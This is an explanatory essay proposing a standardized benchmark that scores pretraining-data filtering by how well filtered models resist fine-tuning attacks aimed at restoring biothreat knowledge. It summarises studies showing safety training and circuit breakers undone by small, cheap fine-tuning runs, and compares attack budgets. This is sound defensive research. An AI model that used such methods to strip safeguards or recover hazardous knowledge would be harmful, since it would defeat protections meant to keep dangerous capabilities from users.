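# Standardized fine-tuning attacks as a way to score pretraining data filtering

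## Pretraining data filtering, fixed-recipe benchmarks and fine-tuning attacks

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, which can contain trillions of words. Pretraining data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from that corpus so that the model never learns the subject. Several recent projects have filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. In a fine-tuning attack, a tester checks how well the filtering holds up by training the finished model a little further, often on the missing subject itself, and then measuring the model's knowledge of that subject.

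Researchers have run fine-tuning attacks on filtered models one project at a time. A proposed benchmark track would standardize them. Its organizers would train one model on each submitted corpus with the same settings, attack all the models in the same way, and rank the corpora by how much of their intended effect survives. If entrants submit corpora meant to shape a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge, the track would have to measure behaviour.

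### From pretraining to fine-tuning

In pretraining, an optimization algorithm runs through the corpus and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Many developers then add a shorter stage, called midtraining or annealing, on more select text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main study of filtering as a defence against fine-tuning attacks, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and annealed them on another 50 billion. For annealing, they refreshed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and raised the share of instructive and specialized text.

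Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, named the two most common techniques at the time. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of the model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. Chat models acquire much of their tendency to refuse harmful requests during post-training.

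Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. Qi and colleagues define it as a search for the change δ to the weights that makes a certain sum over the *n* examples as small as possible. In simplified notation the sum is

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P_{w+\delta}(y_k \mid x_k)$$

In this formula, *w* stands for the weights the developer released, and *P* is the probability that the model with the changed weights gives to an answer. Each example has a prompt *x*, made up of a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and a user's message, and a target answer *y*. The sum shrinks as the target answers become more probable. The formula doesn't depend on what the answers contain, so the same procedure can produce a tutoring chatbot or a model that no longer refuses anything. Fine-tuning is called benign when it has an ordinary purpose and adversarial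 when it aims to bring out what the developer tried to prevent.

In full-parameter fine-tuning, δ can affect every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which uses less memory. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to the large ones. For example, a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for it consists of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory, at about the same quality on the tasks tested.

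### Filtering a corpus

People can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so filtering has to be automated. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage pipeline. First, they used a language model to extract a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 biology documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further review. The rest could go on to a second stage, a small text classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model on the corpus.

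Filters miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless biology, and a stricter filter reduces the first error but increases the second. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to err on the strict side. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. A weaker version used the classifier on the annealing data and removed 4.96% of it. Because filtering leaves less text to train on, the team kept the comparison fair by training each filtered model on slightly more than one pass of the shortened corpus, so that it saw 550 billion tokens, the same number as the model trained on unfiltered data.

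Results from other projects are mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list several studies in which filtering sharply reduced knowledge of dangerous biology and one, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which it did not. They suspect that implementation details matter, but say precise comparison is difficult because developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much compute they used to do it. A benchmark that held everything except the corpus constant would remove much of that difficulty.

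### Why anyone can attack an open-weight model

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can monitor how customers use the model, screen inputs and outputs, and withdraw a faulty version. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside testers found the model excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it released the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy can also switch off any separate content filter that came with it.

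The holder can also change the model itself. Tampering means any change to the weights or internal activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it runs), whether or not the person means harm. Fine-tuning is the best-studied kind. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, a user can train away the model's refusals or train the model directly on the unsafe material. EleutherAI considers the second attack more potent. It also matters most for a model protected only by filtering, which has no refusals to remove.

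Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can only hope to make the attack laborious. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how little of the prevented knowledge or behaviour appears after a stated amount of tampering.

### The fixed recipe in DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, is a benchmark that already ranks corpora by training models on them, to find data that produces more capable models. If two teams each train a model on their own data, one model may do better because of its data, or because of its architecture, learning rate or length of training. DCLM fixes the last three in a standard recipe so that differences in performance can be attributed to the data.

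An entrant picks one of five scales, with models ranging from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then builds a dataset, trains the standard model on it with the standard code, and evaluates the result on 53 tasks. The organizers supply a pool of 240 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Entrants in the filtering track can only select text from this pool, while those in the mixing track can also use other sources. A training run takes 26 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time at the smallest scale and 7,300 hours at the largest, so a group with little money can still take part.

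Both tracks have a safety counterpart, since removing dangerous biology text is a filtering problem and adding text to shape a model's conduct is a mixing problem. But *DataComp-LM* rewards a corpus for what the model can do when training ends. A safety track would reward a corpus for what the model cannot do, or does not tend to do, and would need a test of whether that lasts.

### The proposed track in five steps

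1. **Submit a corpus.** The entrant sends in a pretraining dataset and names its intended effect, such as ignorance of dangerous virology.
2. **Train.** The organizers train a model on it with the fixed recipe, and train one more on the corpus before any intervention. The second model is the unfiltered baseline.
3. **Measure.** They test each model for the target knowledge or behaviour, and separately for general capability.
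4. **Attack.** They fine-tune every model, the baseline included, on the same data for the same length of time.
5. **Measure again.** They repeat the tests from the third step. The score depends on how much of the intended effect is left.

The proposal's second step differs from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), where participants run the training code themselves. An entrant who controlled the training could add a defence unrelated to the corpus and rank higher for it, even though the ranking is meant to compare data. Central training prevents this but requires a lot of compute. At DCLM's largest scale, training on twenty submissions would take 146,000 H100 hours before any attacks were run.

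The third step can use an existing test, WMDP-Bio, to measure knowledge. Its four-way multiple-choice questions, written by specialists, test proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%. The organizers could probably also leave out post-training, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because a model doesn't need to be a fluent chatbot to answer single questions.

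The general-capability test keeps a useless model from winning on its safety score. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) studied post-training defences in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In the 2024 preprint, they call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks, and they observe that overwriting the weights with noise would achieve this. The resulting model would be useless, and pretraining on a corpus of gibberish would have the same effect in a data track.

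### What a score before the attack leaves out

The fourth and fifth steps add cost and considerable disagreement about how to attack the model. The main reason to include them is that post-training safeguards have repeatedly looked sound until someone fine-tuned the model.

Early experiments, on models that have since been superseded, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. In 2023 Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had put through extensive safety training. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the worst possible harmfulness score to 0.3% of the responses. After they fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples for five gradient steps (five adjustments of the weights), the share rose to 50%, and with a hundred examples it reached 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service,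 went from 1.8% to 88.8% after ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Both models would have been rated safe if they had been tested only before fine-tuning. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to reduce a much larger model's refusal rate to about 1%, with one GPU and under $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

Researchers responded with safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks, a method known as TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons, citing earlier tests in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) concludes from several case studies that even an evaluation that includes attacks can easily make a safeguard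 look more durable than it is. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best result to hold up under outside testing is resistance to several hundred steps.

That record is about refusal training and unlearning (post-training meant to erase knowledge), and a corpus track would contain neither. The score before the attack may still not be enough to judge a corpus, even if a model that never saw the virology has no hidden knowledge for an attack to recover. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and the best post-training safeguards were about equally good before any attack, but filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning, so a low score alone doesn't show what produced it. Corpora can also differ in how long their protection lasts. Casper and colleagues gather from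 the studies so far that filtering out a whole scientific domain gives lasting protection, whereas filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, or at niche scientific topics does not. Two submissions could therefore score the same before an attack and differ only after it.

### No ranking of corpora so far

A short, non-exhaustive literature search in October 2026 found no benchmark that ranks pretraining corpora by how well models trained on them resist tampering. The closest published work all tests finished models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for evaluating open-weight models with and without adversarial pressure. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) compare 21 models. They note that their framework could evaluate safeguards that rely on a model's ignorance, but they do not focus on these.

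Studies of safety in pretraining still use their own tests. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) is about using distillation (training one model to match another's output) to pass the benefits of one model's safety pretraining to other models. It fine-tunes each model for one pass through a set of school mathematics problems, and in a separate test replaces a fraction of those problems with unsafe questions and answers. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The two studies measure different things after different fine-tuning, so their results cannot be placed on one scale.

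Ranking finished models also cannot isolate the effect of pretraining data. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) ranked eleven models and suggested that Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini may have ranked first because of its high-quality synthetic training data. They may be right, but Phi-3-Mini also differs from the other models in architecture and post-training, and their comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the data.

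## Recovering hidden knowledge versus learning it anew

A model's score can rise after fine-tuning for two different reasons. For example, a model might do no better than guessing on a multiple-choice virology test, then score 60% after someone trains it on virology papers. It may have recovered knowledge that was already in its weights, because the training broke a safeguard that had kept it from using that knowledge. Or it may have learned the answers for the first time from the papers.

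Recovery and new learning look the same in a table of results, but the number of fine-tuning steps measures how firmly a safeguard holds in the first case and how long the subject takes to teach in the second. An attacker may be able to break a safeguard with text that contains none of the answers, but has to find virology material to teach a model that never learned virology.

### Testing for facts the attack text leaves out

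Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the distinction an exact form. They were studying unlearning, and wanted to know whether it erases knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. Their definition starts from a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after training, and *U* the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information if and only if

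$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps you guess another. If it is zero, someone who could read the weights perfectly would have no better chance of guessing the year than someone who had never seen them. Equivalently, if the organization had been founded in 1949 and every document had said so, the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from the randomness of training.

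A perfect filter meets this condition without any unlearning, because weights trained on a corpus in which nothing depends on *Y* can't depend on *Y* either. Some facts can be inferred from others, though. A model trained on plenty of general biology can guess some virology, so for such facts a filter can at most limit the model to what the rest of the corpus implies.

Nobody can compute the mutual information between a date and several billion weights, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack. They collected facts that give no help with one another and split them at random into a training set *T* and a test set *V*. After applying unlearning to all of them, they fine-tuned the model on *T* and tested it on *V*. Since *T* contains no clue to *V*, a model that then answers *V* correctly must have had the answers already. They reported a recovery rate:

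$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The main tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in *T* and 157 in *V*. They covered three unlearning methods, each tuned so that it lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than erasing it.

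Even complete erasure would not bring the recovery rate down to zero, because a model that has lost a fact still guesses right about a quarter of the time. Deeb and Roger measured this floor with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen these birth years before reached at most 31.2% after training on *T*. When they taught a model the birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, close to that floor. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining, and they advise against judging an unlearning method only on facts learned in fine-tuning.

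They also built a model in which they could be sure the knowledge was hidden. They taught the birth years to the first half of the network's layers, up to 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to suppress the answers. Accuracy fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on *T* raised it to 83%.

This design gives a working definition of recovery for any fine-tuning attack. If the attack text neither contains nor implies a fact, recovery is the rise in accuracy on that fact minus the rise in a never-taught model fine-tuned on the same text. If the attack text does contain the fact, accuracy alone can't distinguish recovery from new learning. The proposed track has this problem, since it would fine-tune a filtered model on text about the missing subject. Deeb and Roger noted that without a reliable baseline, the number of steps in such an attack doesn't show whether the facts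 were hidden or gone. A model that never learned the subject would serve as the baseline, but it would require a pretraining run.

### Identical outputs, different relearning speeds

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained two small models of the same design, each with 100 million parameters. They trained one on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other on the English alone. The English-only model, which they call the oracle, is what a perfect Korean filter would produce.

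Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way. All three models then behaved alike on Korean text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps, repeated the attack at several learning rates, and kept the most successful result for each. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the copy that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. A parallel experiment, with multiplication and division as the knowledge to remove, had the same result.

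These models had been trained to produce matching outputs, so no test of outputs before the attack could have told them apart. They differed in the weights they started from. The attack text was in Korean, so some of what the formerly bilingual model gained was new learning, but the fact that it gained Korean faster than the oracle is evidence of recovery.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a defence. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then distilled the result into a randomly initialized student, which resisted relearning far better than the unlearned model and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. A cheaper version only damages the weights before distilling:

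$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 the student starts as the unlearned model, with its hidden knowledge intact, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. The higher Lee and colleagues set α, the slower the relearning. Recovery and new learning are therefore two ends of a scale, with partly damaged models in between.

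The evidence for the lower-compute version is weaker on a realistic task. It improved resistance over unlearning alone on Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad exam. Other methods reached a similar balance between safety and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text.

Every model in the proposed corpus benchmark track would start from random weights and train only on its own corpus, so a fine-tuning attack on a model trained on a well-filtered corpus would almost certainly measure new learning rather than recovery of hidden knowledge.

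### Filtering and circuit breaking under the same attack

O'Brien and colleagues compared a filtered model with a suppressed one at a much larger scale. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters, and each took about five days to train on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The strong and weak filters differed only in the annealing data, where the weak one removed about half as many documents. To keep the amount of science roughly constant, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

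They tested the models on WMDP-Bio in two forms. One is a multiple-choice set without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other, called cloze, the model never sees the choices side by side, and the tester takes the answer to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. Guessing yields about 25% on the cloze form too. Before any attack the accuracies were:

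| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

The strongly filtered model does no better than chance on the cloze form. Both filtered models still score about nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. This margin could come from knowledge of ordinary biology, documents the filter missed, or skill at taking tests.

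For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training safeguard tries to scramble the model's processing of dangerous material. It trains small LoRA adapters, here at six of the 32 layers, to keep internal activations unchanged on harmless text and point them in a direction unrelated to the original on harmful text. In a second version, the team trained the adapters while an adversary perturbed the activations to recover the unwanted answers. Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on cloze.

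O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the biology documents from which they had drawn the blocklist. They trained for two passes, about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. For each model, two runs changed every weight and two used LoRA. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Mixing in harmless text did not make the attack stronger.

The filtered models resisted these runs better than the circuit-broken ones, which is the basis for the tenfold margin over post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues plot the accuracies after the attack but give no figures, so the gap remaining at step 10,000 is hard to state exactly. The margin also compares two different quantities, because the attack only had to undo circuit breaking in a model that had already learned the biology, while the filtered models had to learn the biology from the attack text.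 The comparison is fair from an attacker's point of view, since an attacker cares only about the total effort, but it doesn't show that filtering is a stronger version of what circuit breaking does.

### Fine-tuning on text without the answers

O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the attack with only one change, replacing the biology documents with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology did not change.

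This comes close to a clean test of recovery under the working definition above. General encyclopedia articles teach a model little of the specialist virology in WMDP-Bio, so the circuit-broken model must already have had most of the answers it began to give. O'Brien and colleagues quote a likely explanation from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay in place. A filtered model doesn't have this wrapper, but a circuit-broken model does, and it wears away because training on WikiText does nothing to preserve it.

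A second experiment supports the same conclusion, although O'Brien and colleagues ran it to test whether the filtered models did badly only because filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 exam questions, after using the blocklist to remove dangerous biology. On the multiple-choice WMDP-Bio set, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the filtered model 1.96, so the gap between them stayed just under ten points. If the filtered model had known the answers and lacked only practice in giving them, this training should have narrowed the gap.

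Neither experiment proves that the knowledge is absent. Deeb and Roger warn that a model could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that exposing some would not expose the rest. Benign fine-tuning would also fail to reveal knowledge hidden this way. For a filtered model, a better argument for absence than the test result is that the developer removed the documents and nothing in the procedure would have added the knowledge.

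That argument depends on what the corpus contains, so it would not always hold in a track that let entrants add text. An entrant could leave the virology in and add thousands of documents that train the model to answer virology questions wrongly. Pretraining would then suppress the skill without removing it, and the model might score well before the attack. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea on top of their strong filter, mixing deliberately false biology written by another language model into the annealing data. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple choice, but in the other tests it often increased the model's knowledge. Their result suggests the trick is difficult, but a WikiText run on every submission could check for it with little compute.

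### Measuring relearning in tokens

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give the clearest published figures on relearning speed. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of them. Their weak filter removed the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labels as biology, and their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. (These are not the strong and weak filters of O'Brien and colleagues.) As an example of unlearning, they used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction.

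Their own proposal is a form of knowledge localization. They reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. During pretraining, text labelled as biology can change only this reserved part. They switch the reserved part off for some of the text known to be about other subjects, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

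To measure relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until its loss on biology (its average error in predicting the next token) fell to that of a model trained on everything. The RMU model needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, or 85 million, and the strictly filtered and localized models each needed 350 steps, or 92 million.

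Biology made up 3.7% of the original corpus's 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models caught up after training on 62% to 67% of that amount of biology text, which is roughly what one would expect of models that could already handle English well but were learning biology from the beginning. The RMU model caught up after less than a tenth of that amount. This looks like recovery of hidden knowledge, even though the attack text contained the missing subject.

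The localized model is harder to classify because its pretraining did include the biology. Its total of 350 steps puts it with the filtered models. But when it was compared with filtered models that started with about the same general ability, its biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, then followed the same curve. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that some of the biology was erased only superficially and came back easily. The step count alone would not show this. Track organizers could record the model's score at many points during the attack and treat a steep early rise as a sign of recovery.

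All of this evidence comes from loss measurements on small models. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, and caution that loss may not reflect what a model can do.

### When the filter misses documents

Filters miss some of the documents they are meant to remove. On a labelled test set, the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used caught about 98% of the documents related to biological threats. A model trained on the filtered data has therefore still been trained on a little virology. A fine-tuning attack would start from that partial knowledge, rather than recovering knowledge hidden by a safeguard or teaching the subject from nothing.

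The effect of a small leak is uncertain. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. With data filtering, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a small share of the Spanish text got past the filter. They cite work by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. If leaked virology text has a similar effect, a larger model needs a more accurate filter for the same protection. However, the strongly filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored at chance on the cloze questions despite its leaks. That score shows only that the model did not favour the right answers enough to choose them more often than chance. The weights may still make those answers slightly more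 likely, and a short attack could be enough to make the model choose them.

Shilov and colleagues measure a leak as the amount of Spanish text that would give an ordinary model the same loss. To make this conversion, they trained a series of ordinary models with known amounts of Spanish added and recorded the loss of each. A localized model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish had about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the amount. For a plain filter the two numbers are equal by definition, since any text that gets through trains the whole network.

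In a contest between corpora, a leak should count against the entrant, because the model learned from the leaked documents and an attacker would benefit. But the result can be hard to interpret, because the same attack might succeed against two submissions after the same number of steps for different reasons. One filter might have let some virology through, while the other kept a lot of helpful general biology. Deeb and Roger's design could help to tell these cases apart. The organizers would fine-tune each model on half of the facts the filters were meant to remove and test it on the other half. A model trained on leaked documents that contained the second half should improve on it more than a model that was not.

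### When the corpus keeps neighbouring science

Filtering removes facts but leaves most of a model's ability to understand them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. A model that can understand a virology paper in its prompt can also learn from virology papers during fine-tuning, and it will probably learn faster the more related science it knows.

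The two Wikipedia filters allow a rough check. Shilov and colleagues measured each filter's damage to neighbouring subjects by estimating how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It would need 7% less for the weak filter and 67% less for the strict one. The strict filter therefore did heavy damage to these subjects, while resistance to fine-tuning rose by 8%, from 325 steps to 350. That gain may be less certain than it looks, because all the published step counts are multiples of 25 and the difference could be a single measuring interval.

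The gain may not come from the missing chemistry and medicine either. Articles filed under medicine contain a good deal of biology, so the strict filter also let less biology through. The experiment can't separate the two effects. That would require removing the stray biology from the medical articles while keeping the rest of their text.

A model that already knows a neighbouring science, such as immunology, is easier to teach virology, so its low resistance score is accurate. But immunology is also useful for other purposes. If a track scored only resistance, entrants would do best by removing all life sciences from their training data, so the general-capability test would need questions on ordinary biology as well as on history and law. O'Brien and colleagues tracked high-school and college biology separately for a similar reason.

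### When the model learns everything slowly

The last hard case, a corpus that leaves a model slow to learn anything, would undermine a ranking most directly. Suppose an entrant submits a repetitive, low-quality corpus. The model trained on it would take a long time to learn virology from the attack text, but it would take just as long to learn tax law, so its resistance to the attack would not come from filtering. A minimum score for general capability would exclude the worst of these corpora, but a model can meet that minimum with what it already knows and still be slow to learn more.

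Shilov and colleagues examined a related problem. Their localized model was slightly worse on general knowledge than the filtered ones, so they asked whether its resistance might reflect a poorer model overall. To check, they attacked earlier checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of the filtered models, chosen so that their general loss roughly matched the localized model's. The localized model still needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one. This comparison evens out how much the models know at the start, but it doesn't measure how fast they learn.

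No study discussed here has measured learning speed for this purpose, so what follows is a proposal. The organizers would fine-tune every model a second time, with the same number of tokens, the same learning rate and the same number of steps as in the attack, on text about an unrelated subject that none of the models had met. They would then adjust the attack result for the speed at which each model learned that subject. Let *N* be the number of steps a submission's model needs to reach the unfiltered baseline's original score on the target subject. Let *C* be the number it needs to reach some fixed score on the control subject, and *C*₀ the number the baseline needs for the same thing. The adjusted resistance is

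$$N_{\text{adj}} = N \times \frac{C_0}{C}$$

In an invented example, the baseline learns the control subject in 1,000 steps. The model trained on corpus A resists the attack for 3,000 steps and also learns the control subject in 1,000, so its adjusted figure is still 3,000. The model trained on corpus B resists for 4,500 steps but needs 2,000 to learn the control subject, so its adjusted figure is 2,250. Corpus B therefore scores higher than corpus A on the raw count but lower after the adjustment.

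The control subject should be unrelated to the target and new to every model. If it were chemistry, a model whose filter had removed chemistry along with virology would seem to learn slowly in general, and the filter would lose credit for a real effect. The need for new material rules out Wikipedia text for models like those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose annealing data included 3.68 billion tokens of it. Random birth years, which Deeb and Roger used, are certain to be new, but they test only rote memory, and learning virology takes more than that. A private textbook on an invented science would be a closer match but more work to produce. The formula also assumes that a model that learns slowly is slow by the same factor on every subject, which the organizers could check by testing a few models on two control subjects.

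Some indirect evidence suggests that slow learning does not explain the main result of O'Brien and colleagues. When they fine-tuned two of their models on exam questions, they also tested them on LAMBADA, a benchmark unrelated to biology in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. After the same training, the two models finished almost level: the unfiltered model rose from 51.87% to 61.58%, and the weakly filtered one from 54.10% to 61.73%. This comparison covers only one benchmark and one filtered model, and both models had already had plenty of practice at the task, so it can't replace a control run on a new subject.

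## How large the attack should be

A long enough attack will teach any filtered model the missing subject, so a resistance result means little unless it is reported with the attack budget, the limit the tester sets on the attack. Researchers have stated budgets in training steps, examples, tokens, computation and money. Two attacks can differ greatly in size when measured in one of these units and be similar in another.

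### Steps, examples and tokens

The amount of text in a fine-tuning step depends on the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each weight update) and the length of the examples. O'Brien and colleagues used batches of 16 examples with up to 2,048 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens per step at most. The figures from Shilov and colleagues work out at about 520,000 tokens per step, half of them biology. Their weakly filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 325 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack for 10,000 steps, about thirty times as many, but used less than twice as many tokens (about 305 million against 170 million).

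Multiplying steps, batch size and maximum example length gives only an upper limit on the number of training tokens. For O'Brien and colleagues the product is 328 million tokens, 7% more than they report, perhaps because some examples were shorter than the maximum or because they rounded the number of steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned for 500 steps with batches of eight and the same maximum length, which gives an upper limit of about 8 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 20 times as many steps and, by their reported count, about 37 times as many tokens.

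A budget in tokens alone can mislead too, because the number of training steps also matters. Dahlgren and Muhamed repeated their attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with batches of four, which halved the number of tokens but not the number of steps. The model's safety and general ability changed in nearly the same way. Its overall resistance score was 0.292, against 0.314 with the larger batches, in a ranking where scores ran from 0.145 to 0.358. If only tokens mattered, the halved attack should have done clearly less damage. The check covered one model with 100 questions per test, so it could have missed a modest effect.

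Token counts also include repeated text and harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues made two passes over about 152 million tokens of biology. One of Dahlgren and Muhamed's four attacks starts with harmless text and switches to biology partway through, so only some of its tokens are about biology.

The number of unique examples is a better measure of how much material an attacker has to collect, but researchers use the word "example" for very different things. Deeb and Roger counted each question as an example. O'Brien and colleagues counted 80,000 examples from 24,453 biology papers, presumably because most papers were too long for a 2,048-token window and had to be split.

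### Compute and money

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. A standard estimate for training is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For the attack by O'Brien and colleagues this gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Because *P* is in the formula, the same compute buys more tokens on a smaller model. On the 412-million-parameter model at the smallest scale of *DataComp-LM*, it would pay for about 5 billion tokens. A model of that size would see about 8.2 billion in its whole pretraining under a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so an attack with equal compute would come close to pretraining it again.

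Money is the easiest unit for outsiders to understand, but processor prices vary between providers and from year to year. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour per processor, 17 hours on two processors costs about $100, less than the $200 limit that Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 for removing refusals from a model ten times larger. Neither figure includes the labour of finding and preparing the text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the greater obstacle.

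### Past attacks, from eight steps to 10,000

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier studies, all of which tried to bring out dual-use biology knowledge (useful for both medicine and weapons) in models with at least a billion parameters. The shortest attack, by Hu and colleagues (2024), ran for eight steps. Che and colleagues (2025) used 16 steps with large batches, while Łucki and colleagues (2024) used 3,000 steps with a batch size of one. The table leaves out four of the studies, which ran for between 15 and 1,470 steps. Its last column, added here, multiplies steps by batch size.

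| Study | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

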